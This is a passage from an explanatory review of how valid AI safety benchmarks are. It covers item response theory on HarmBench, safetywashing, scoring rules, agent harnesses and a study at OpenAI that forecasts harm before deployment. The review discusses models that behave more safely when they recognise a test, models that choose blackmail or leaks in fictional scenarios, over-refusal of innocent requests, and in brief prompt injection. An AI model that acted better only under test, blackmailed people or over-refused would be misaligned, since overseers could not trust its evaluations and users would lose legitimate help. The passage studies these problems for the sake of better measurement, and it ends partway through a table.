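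The ungrouped version with three dimensions reached only 0.284, although it is more flexible than the version that sorts the items by type. It had to estimate 2,631 numbers instead of 1,039, and probably fitted some noise as a result. Sorting by type gave better predictions, which suggests that HarmBench's three types of request correspond to differences in how models behave. Sorting by seven topics worked about as well as sorting by three types, so we can't tell from these data how many dimensions there are.

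The 0.470 probably comes from a failed fit. The two-parameter formula includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the data used for estimation at least as well, but the audit's fit statistics imply that it did considerably worse. Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore exaggerate the case for several dimensions. Comparing 0.258 with 0.322 avoids this problem. So does comparing only models with equal discriminations, where three dimensions lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

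The three abilities are related but not interchangeable. Direct and contextual refusal correlate at 0.785, whereas copyright correlates with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly attribute these lower correlations to memorisation. A model's ability to reproduce a song lyric depends mostly on having memorised it during training, so a model that never learned the words can pass without refusing anything.

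To test whether only the copyright items measured something separate, the audit removed them and compared a one-dimensional model with a two-dimensional one. The two-dimensional model predicted better in all five splits, but the gain was small. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the observed response from about 0.75 to 0.76. The comparison may also have favored two dimensions, because the one-dimensional baseline used the two-parameter formula, which had fitted the full set very poorly, and the audit reports no Rasch result for the reduced set. The evidence for separating copyright from the rest is strong, but combining direct and contextual requests may be acceptable for a rough comparison of models.

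### Equally able models from different developers

The audit's other test compares models from different developers. If a single tendency to refuse drives the replies, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing any given item. Psychometricians call a violation of this "differential item functioning". School testers check for it to find questions that are harder for one group of pupils than for equally able pupils in another.

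The test compares only models of similar ability, so a difference in average scores between groups doesn't count as a violation. Closed models passed 78% of the HarmBench items and open-weight models 51%, but the main test flagged no items when it compared the two groups.

Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability. For each item, they then combined the comparisons within the bands into one odds ratio, a method named after Mantel and Haenszel:

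$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band $s$, $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic models, and $N_s$ is the total number of models. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups. In an invented example with one band, 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 1 of 4 Anthropic models pass, so the ratio is $(6 \times 3)/(2 \times 1) = 9$.

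With so few models, large ratios often arise by chance. The audit therefore simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme item in each. It flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of the recorded items.

When Stewart and colleagues matched models on the single HarmBench score, the test flagged 13 items. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright ability, it flagged one. A second method, which treats ability as continuous instead of dividing it into bands, flagged 17 items with the single score and two with the separate abilities. The likely reason is that models with the same overall score can have different strengths, so matching on that score pairs models that aren't equally able on a given type of item.

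Better matching shrank the differences between developers' models but probably didn't remove them. Stewart and colleagues note that the three separate abilities are estimated from the same items being tested, so matching on them can hide real differences between developers. A looser cutoff, which judges each item on its own, flagged 94 items when models were matched on the single score and 50 when they were matched on the three abilities. Chance alone would produce about 20. Matching by harm topic also left two cybercrime items flagged.

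### Eight benchmarks and three factors

People often treat different safety benchmarks, such as HarmBench, as measures of the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues examined this assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), using eight benchmarks and 192 models. They analyzed the underlying structure using only the 134 models with a valid grade on every item.

They estimated a single ability for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance between models, two for 69% and three for 77%.

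| Factor | Benchmarks | How the study graded them |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (innocent requests that look harmful) at the opposite end | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) | A text-similarity measure; a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health questions) | Matching fixed strings of text |

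Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so running both adds little. Each correlates at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering innocent requests. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse innocent ones more often. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

These correlations are a problem for anyone who averages the benchmarks. If most of the tests in a suite reward refusal, a model can raise its average by refusing more of everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard form a much more coherent scale when the OR-Bench-Hard scores are reversed, with the average correlation between the three rising from −0.18 to 0.78. But the resulting scale measures strictness, and a high score isn't necessarily good, because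 the scale gives credit for refusing innocent questions.

The factor names need caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs, and some of the groupings are odd. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests but falls under "contextual harm" with a health benchmark, and Do-Not-Answer falls under "truthfulness". Some of the separation between factors could come from the grading methods, because language models graded all four benchmarks in the first group, while the study used string matching only for AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Regrading AdvBench with a language-model judge would be an easy way to check this.

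They are also unsure about the number of factors. Estimating one ability per benchmark assumes that each benchmark has only one dimension, which the HarmBench audit gives reason to doubt. To check this, they dropped the assumption and analysed 5,055 items directly, testing predictions on models left out of the fitting. The log-likelihood, a measure of predictive success, improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, by 6,794 with a third and by 2,286 with a fourth. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They firmly conclude that there are at least two dimensions.

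### The case for one latent safety score

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a single "latent safety ability" to each of six benchmarks and judged the assumptions behind it reasonable for one-shot tests. On every benchmark, the ability estimates gave almost the same ranking of models as the ordinary scores, with rank correlations from 0.97 to 1.00. The fitted formula also reproduced the share of models that passed each item, with a typical error of at most 0.04.

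These results are weak evidence for a single attribute. The two-parameter estimate is roughly a weighted count of passes, so it will usually rank models much as an unweighted count does, however many attributes the items measure. A combined test of algebra and swimming could produce the same agreement. HarmBench is a direct example, because Spagliardi and colleagues and the audit both took their HarmBench grades from HELM. There, a single ability can reproduce the ranking and still predict individual replies worse than three abilities do.

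The formula can also easily reproduce each item's pass rate, because it has a separate difficulty for every item. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that they checked these pass rates on the same data they used to fit the formula. They didn't fit a version with several dimensions for comparison.

They also argue that latent ability can separate models whose ordinary scores have bunched at the top. On Anthropic's red-team conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. Expressed as log-odds, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 are already 3.8 units apart:

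$$\ln\frac{0.999}{0.001} - \ln\frac{0.957}{0.043} \approx 6.9 - 3.1 = 3.8$$

The benchmark has 1,000 items, so a score of 0.999 means the model failed one of them. One or two replies can greatly change an estimate at that end of the scale.

The paper makes a better case for using fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, testing each model on six items chosen to suit it produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. On HarmBench, random items did as well as carefully chosen ones. Using fewer items is worthwhile, but as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, estimating an incoherent composite score more efficiently does not make it coherent.

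These papers disagree less than their methods suggest. Spagliardi and colleagues concede that safety might not be a single trait, since a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. They recommend trying several dimensions in future work.

### Few models, related models and machine judges

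Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, so psychometricians can estimate each item's properties fairly precisely. In the HarmBench audit, the test-takers are models, and there is only about one model for every five items. To test how stable the estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 76%. Conclusions about groups of items are therefore more reliable than conclusions about any single item.

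The models aren't independent of one another either. The audit's 81 entries include three sizes of GPT-5, and they list DeepSeek R1 twice, once with its reasoning hidden. Closely related models tend to pass and fail the same items. Stewart and colleagues hid individual responses at random, so the fitting data often included a related model's response to the same item. A version with more dimensions can make more use of these similarities. Hiding all of one developer's models would be a harder test and would show whether the three-part structure carries over to a new family.

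Machine judges could also create false structure. A judge that is equally strict with every model only makes some items look more difficult. But if a judge gives one developer's models credit for their long warnings, those models will pass some items more often than their ability predicts, which could look like an extra dimension or a difference between developers. Stewart and colleagues used only HELM's two judges and didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, so their findings apply to HELM's version of the test.

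### What one clean dimension would leave open

These limits make the number of dimensions uncertain, but the evidence is strong enough to reject the view that HELM's HarmBench score measures a single tendency to refuse. On Borsboom's account, this is a basic failure of validity, because a test can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist.

An average of several attributes can still be useful if someone justifies the weights. If every item has equal weight, HarmBench's 100 copyright items count for nearly twice as much as its 56 items on chemical and biological harm. That may suit someone concerned mainly with copyright, but it's hard to see why anyone worried about mass casualties would accept it. Reporting the three types separately avoids the problem.

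If the audit had found one clean dimension, that would have removed an objection but not shown what the dimension was. The analysis uses only passes and failures, so the researcher has to name the attribute. Stanford University's *Conclusion*, the textbook's last chapter, describes diagnostics of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

The number of dimensions also depends on which models are tested. If every developer trains its models to refuse both spyware and weapons requests, the two kinds of refusal will rise and fall together and look like one attribute. Once someone releases a model trained to refuse only one kind, the two could appear as separate attributes.

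Even a dimension found consistently across many models might have little to do with the hazard. If every harmful request in a benchmark contained an alarming word such as "bomb" or "poison", and models differed only in how strongly they reacted to such words, one dimension would fit the responses almost perfectly. The highest-scoring model would still help an attacker who chose milder words.

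## Ruling out other explanations of a safe-looking score

Even if a benchmark measured a single attribute, that attribute might not be safety. A model may score well because it is more capable than its rivals, because the scoring rule rewards a policy that ignores the content of the items, or because of the software around it. It may also recognise the test and behave better than it would with real users. Telling these apart from real safety requires a check on which the explanations predict different results.

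### General capability

More capable models know more facts and follow instructions more reliably. If a safety test depends on these skills, scores will rise with each new generation of models even if developers do nothing about safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was among the chat models of the time in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that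 the orders are reversed.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about as strongly is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
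| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | A language-model judge likes its replies | 0.79 |
| BBQ, passages that contain the answer | It picks the right person | 0.77 |
| BBQ, passages that don't | It avoids guessing from a stereotype | −0.37 |
| HarmBench under three kinds of attack | It still refuses | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
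| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks had high correlations. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, says that some safety properties improve with scale and others do not. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

In half of BBQ's questions, the passage contains the answer. These questions mostly test reading comprehension, and BBQ includes them only for comparison with the other half, which are ambiguous. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric.

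Capability can also enter through the formula for the score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } q(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure based on the calibration error alone correlated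 at only 0.20.

For HarmBench, the 2024 results count against the capability explanation, because more capable models did slightly worse under attack. However, a correlation of −0.3 across about 26 models is hard to distinguish from zero, and all of the models are now old. Ren and colleagues also tested HarmBench under attack, whereas HELM sends the plain requests. HELM publishes its results, so anyone could repeat the calculation for the plain requests with newer models.

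#### When safety really does improve with capability

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is invalid, because a real safety property may also improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine will probably recommend fewer dangerous doses, so a good test of dosage advice should correlate with medical knowledge. Ren and colleagues accept that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates highly with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property. They mainly advise safety researchers to prioritize problems that won't go away as models get larger.

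So the correlation with capability is better evidence that a safety score is redundant than that it is wrong. Someone who already knows how capable a model is will learn little more from its TruthfulQA score, even if truthfulness prevents harm. A developer who presents that score as the result of safety work is making a further claim, which a comparison with equally capable models could test.

Improvement on one property also doesn't mean total risk has fallen. Models that did better on TruthfulQA in 2024 generally knew more about biological weapons too.

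#### Holding capability fixed

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of comparison to tests of AI agents, which are models that can take actions with tools. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to analyse.

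Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging scores on two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then compared the safety scores with three outcomes from other tests. To adjust for capability, they ranked the models on every measure, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left.

| | Completes retail service tasks | Avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Refuses harmful requests under attack |
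|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, no adjustment | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (balanced accuracy), adjusted | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Differences in capability don't fully explain the agreement between AgentHarm scores and refusal under attack, which held even among models of similar capability (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a test of that behaviour but doesn't establish that it predicts safety in general. The rest of the table shows no clear relationships, but this is only weak evidence that none exist. For task success, the comparison could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

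Small groups of models can also produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation between capability and good behaviour in the fictional scenarios shrank from −0.44 to −0.16, although the uncertainty was too large to be sure that the correlation had really changed. A capability correlation from a dozen models should therefore be treated as very weak evidence.

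Adjusting for exam scores doesn't account for a model's ability to use tools, which exams don't test. AgentHarm gives points for each part of a harmful task that an agent completes, and its safety score is one minus the result. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails therefore counts as safe. Among the 18 models that completed all three widely used tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have refused more often than the others or been worse at carrying out the tasks. AgentHarm records refusals separately, so reporting them next to the safety score would help show which.

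### The scoring rule

R-Judge's headline measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. Let $p$ be the share of records that really are unsafe. The program catches all of them, so its recall is 1. A share $p$ of its verdicts is correct, so its precision is $p$. Its score is

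$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of $1.054/1.527 \approx 0.690$. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this program, between 0.30 and 0.57. On a test with 90% unsafe records, the same program would score 0.947.

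The program does so well because F1 gives no direct credit for correctly clearing a harmless record. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging recall with specificity, the share of harmless records that the model clears:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

The program now gets $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. A program that always answers "safe" gets $(0 + 1)/2$, which is also 0.5. One that answers "unsafe" at random with probability $q$ has an expected recall of $q$ and an expected specificity of $1-q$, so it also averages 0.5. Any program that ignores the records will therefore score about 0.5, however many of them are unsafe.

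This makes a considerable difference for some models. The recall figures below and the F1 scores for Llama and Claude are calculated from the other values that Wang and colleagues report.

| | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
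| Claude 3 Haiku | about 0.62 | 0.40 | about 0.57 | 0.51 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have almost the same F1, but Llama labels nearly everything unsafe, while o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm and misses almost half of the unsafe records. Wang and colleagues say that all five models that score below the constant program can tell safe records from unsafe ones. That seems too strong for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy is within sampling error of chance (0.5), but their criticism of F1 holds either way.

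Balanced accuracy treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, which may be wrong for a system that monitors agents with access to a bank account. Its correlation with MMLU is also 0.71, compared with 0.16 for specificity alone, so general capability is harder to rule out as the explanation for a good score. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since telling dangerous actions from harmless ones takes understanding, but a reader who wants to know whether safety work improved a model would still have to compare it with equally capable models.

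#### Constant answers on refusal tests

A model that refused every request would score almost perfectly on HarmBench, but mixing harmful and innocent requests in one test can create the opposite problem.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, of which a model should answer 375 and refuse 125. A program that answered every prompt would be right 75% of the time, slightly more often than the six models in the study, which averaged 74.5%.

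The models still distinguished harmful prompts from innocent ones better than the program did. They wrongly refused 30.9% of the innocent prompts, which implies that they correctly refused about 91% of the harmful ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.80, against 0.5 for the program. The headline percentage doesn't show this difference because three-quarters of the prompts are innocent. Calculating the scores of a few constant programs takes minutes, and benchmark developers could publish them next to every set of results.

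The method used to grade individual replies can also mislead. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras identified refusals by searching for key phrases. The final version uses a language model to judge them, and agreement between the two methods was poor (0.35, where 0 is chance). The phrase search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one of them, a measure of how DeepSeek V3.2 handled borderline requests changed from a fall of 14.2 percentage points to a rise of 3.6.

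### The harness

Most safety benchmarks send a prompt directly to a model and grade the reply. In products, a model usually works inside a harness (Gringras calls it a scaffold), the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and decides when to call it again. A score from the bare model or a different harness may not apply to the product.

Gringras tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of sycophancy questions, and the combined refusal set. Each model answered the same items directly and through three harnesses. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis, and analysed 60,112 responses.

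| Harness | How it works | Average change in safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers | −7.3 points |

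The first two changes are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe response per 14 questions.

The share of variance a factor explains is a poor guide to its practical importance. The harness explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Yet pass rates were 75.9% for direct prompting and 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% for the three harnesses, so one harness lowered safety by about seven points. The variance of those four rates is about 0.0009, while a single pass-or-fail result with an average of 73.7% has a variance of about 0.194. The harness share therefore comes to about 0.4%, close to the published figure. It is this small because most of the variance comes from differences between individual questions and models. The benchmark share is larger mainly because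 some benchmarks are much harder than others. Directly prompted models passed 90.8% of BBQ items but only 33.8% of the sycophancy items.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy questions and Llama 4 gained 18.8, but the average change was only 0.4 points. Someone choosing between these two models for a map-reduce product would learn very little from the average and could be misled by the direct scores.

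#### What map-reduce changes

Part of the map-reduce result comes from how the harness handles multiple-choice questions. When it splits a question into parts, the separate calls usually don't receive the answer options. After Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four models regained between 40% and 91% of their lost score, but Llama 4 regained none. The fall in score is real for anyone who runs these tests through this harness, but it doesn't show that the models became that much more biased or dishonest.

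In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, their safety rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 on sycophancy with the options (57% to 42%), but Opus 4.6 led without them (75% to 60%). Some of these differences may come from grading, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the free-text ones.

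The critic in the multi-agent harness, which told the model to look for bias among other problems, had a different side effect. It made the model more reluctant to name anyone on BBQ questions, even when the passage said who was responsible. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage contains the answer, while the share of correct "unknown" replies rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where it doesn't. On a bias test with only unanswerable questions, this change would have looked like an improvement.

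Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. The study covers only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, so its results don't show how a harness would affect help with weapons or cyberattacks.

#### Items that didn't test safety

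Gringras originally registered a sycophancy test of 500 questions, taken from a collection of evaluations that Anthropic had produced with a language model. The questions turned out to be factual ones about AI systems, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, and a model can't flatter a user by answering those correctly. Gringras added a real set of sycophancy questions and kept the original 500 as a comparison test with no safety content.

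None of the three harnesses significantly lowered scores on the factual questions. If no one had noticed that these questions don't measure sycophancy, the paper could have reported that resistance to sycophancy holds up well in every harness. The error would not have shown up in the statistics, because factual questions can also produce orderly scores. To find it, someone had to read the questions and consider what a wrong answer would show.

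#### When the harness does the task

A harness can also remove the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ComtradeBench, a capability test in which an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

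The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the list itself, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The official scorer was also faulty because it checked the format of the list and the agent's own report but never compared the records with the true ones. An invented list scored 0.987, the same as a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues changed the harness and the scorer separately, using seven models on one task with five runs each.

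| | Official scorer | Comparison with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | All seven score 0.987 | All seven score 1.000 |
| The model makes the decisions | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the standard harness, the seven models submitted identical files, so even a better scorer couldn't have told them apart. When the models made the decisions themselves, four submitted perfect lists, GPT-4o averaged 0.400, and two scored zero. The official scorer rated the four perfect models from 0.768 to 0.948, although their data was equally good.

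ComtradeBench doesn't measure safety, but the same fault could easily occur in a safety test. If the harness blocks every attempt to delete a file, a careful model and a reckless one will both delete nothing. The score would be good evidence about that combination of model and harness, but no evidence about how the model would behave in a product without the block.

Zhang and colleagues also checked τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents whose scorer does compare outcomes with the correct result. Switching between its four supplied harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 0.267. With 15 tasks per combination, that is a gap of four tasks, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that harnesses matter more than models on τ-bench, but a gap that large would be enough to reorder most leaderboards if it held up in a larger test.

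This means testing a model in the harness its users will have and publishing the harness with the score. Gringras recommends the same after finding that a composite of the four benchmarks had an estimated reliability of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. That range runs from useless to very good, so it doesn't support basing a release decision on the composite alone.

### Recognition of the test

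Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for a safety score if the model behaves differently as a result. A driving examiner faces the same problem with a person who drives carefully during the test and speeds afterwards.

A simple formula separates recognition from its effect. Let $r$ be the share of test items on which the model recognises a test, and let the two values of $s$ be its rates of safe behaviour with and without recognition:

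$$\text{test score} = r \times s_{\text{aware}} + (1-r) \times s_{\text{unaware}}$$

A model that behaves more safely when it recognises a test can score well and still behave much worse in use. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises three-quarters of the test items, its score will be $0.75 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.80 \approx 0.94$. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, it will behave safely in about 81% of them, so unsafe behaviour will be about three times as common in use as in the test.

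A benchmark with 40,000 similar items would give the same misleading 0.94, only more precisely. Using that score to predict real-world behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way during testing and in real use, and more test results can't establish this.

The formula also shows that recognition doesn't distort the score in two cases. The first is when the model behaves safely equally often whether or not it recognises a test. The second is when it suspects a test as often in use as it does during testing. The second case may be fairly common for HarmBench's direct requests, because a one-sentence request for a keystroke recorder looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. The gap may be larger for agent tests, which often place a model in an invented company with artificial emails and files.

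#### Measuring recognition and its effect

One way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to show it a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which is which. Balanced accuracy is a suitable score, because a model that always answers "test" gets only 0.5. This method measures whether the model can tell the difference when asked, but the model may not consider the question during an ordinary task.

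Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. This catches unprompted recognition but probably undercounts it, since a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. If a newer model makes fewer such remarks, it may recognise fewer tests or just mention them less.

Neither method shows that recognition changes behaviour. Comparing transcripts with and without such remarks gives some evidence, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the most artificial scenarios may also involve the most obvious harms, which a model would refuse anyway. A better check is to compare the model's behaviour across several versions of the same scenario that differ only in how realistic they are. If the model behaves steadily less safely as the scenarios become more realistic, recognition is a plausible cause.

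Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try a more direct experiment. They look for a pattern in that activity that distinguishes test transcripts from real ones, weaken it while the model takes a safety test, and see whether the model behaves worse. Changing this activity can make the model behave worse for unrelated reasons, so they also need to make an equally large but arbitrary change for comparison.

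#### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Some existing results are consistent with evaluation awareness but don't establish it. In the fictional scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, Mistral Large chose to blackmail someone or leak information in 85% of decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%. A model that recognised the scenario as artificial might behave well for that reason, or it might treat the scenario as a story and choose the harmful action because it suits the plot. The percentages alone don't show whether recognition affected either model, so they aren't enough to conclude that o3-mini is much safer.

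Gringras suggests that the harness results could arise without the models recognising a test. If developers train models to behave safely in direct conversations with a fixed format, the good behaviour may be tied to that setting and could weaken inside a harness. Gringras didn't have access to the models' training data and offers this only as a hypothesis.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If safe behaviour is tied to a format, developers can train and test models in more formats. If a model recognises tests, adding formats may not close the gap, because the model could recognise those too. Testers could vary format and realism separately to help tell the two explanations apart. They can also build test items from realistic conversations, which give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but they would still need to measure how often it recognises these items as tests.

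A model that refuses a request in a safety test might have a stable tendency to refuse, or it might be reacting to being tested. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so these checks are needed to distinguish them.

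## Comparing scores with harm in real use

Ruling out other explanations of a safety benchmark score doesn't show that the score tracks real-world harm. Testing that claim requires comparing scores with an outcome outside the benchmark, which testers call a criterion. The natural criterion is the rate of harm among real users. The comparison only works if the harm, or some step towards it, happens often enough to measure.

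### Setting up the comparison

A benchmark might test how chatbots reply to messages about self-harm. Researchers could compare its scores with the rate of unsafe replies in real conversations, or with hospital admissions. Replies are easy to collect because the developer already has them. Admissions are much closer to the harm people care about, but hospitals rarely know which chatbot a patient used. If researchers use only replies, they can show that the benchmark tracks unsafe replies in real use, but they need a separate argument that those replies lead to injuries.

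The conversations used to measure harm should come from the product and users that the claim is about. A low rate of unsafe replies to office workers doesn't show much about the safety of a companion app for teenagers.

Researchers should also write down their forecasts, scoring rule and baseline before they see the outcomes. If they choose these afterwards, they can nearly always find some agreement between forecasts and outcomes. The baseline matters because many rates change little between releases, so "the same as last time" is often a good forecast.

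Finally, they should report how large the errors were and how much of that could be chance. If a sample contains $k$ cases, chance alone typically moves the count by about $\sqrt{k}$. A behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies gives about 10 cases in 200,000 replies, with a chance error of about 3. Comparing two models takes far more data. The number of replies needed from each, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, is roughly

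$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000 requires about 1.6 million replies from each model. Few organisations other than the developers have that many.

### Simulating a release at OpenAI

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, carried out what is probably the most complete published check of this kind. They work at OpenAI, so they could use real ChatGPT conversations. Their method has five steps:

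1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate in the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

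The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 came from two weeks in March 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.4. The sample leaves out business customers, programmers who use the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT use, and other customers may see quite different rates.

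For GPT-5.4, the study compared the simulation with two baselines. The first simply repeats the rates measured for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. The second uses a safety benchmark of the ordinary kind, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts and reports when it releases models. It consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. To turn its failure rate $x$ into a forecast of the rate $q$ in real use, Williams and colleagues fitted

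$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

separately for each of nine categories. Each fit used only three earlier models, which is very little data for estimating two numbers.

The forecasts and outcomes for all 20 categories, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.4 in real use | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
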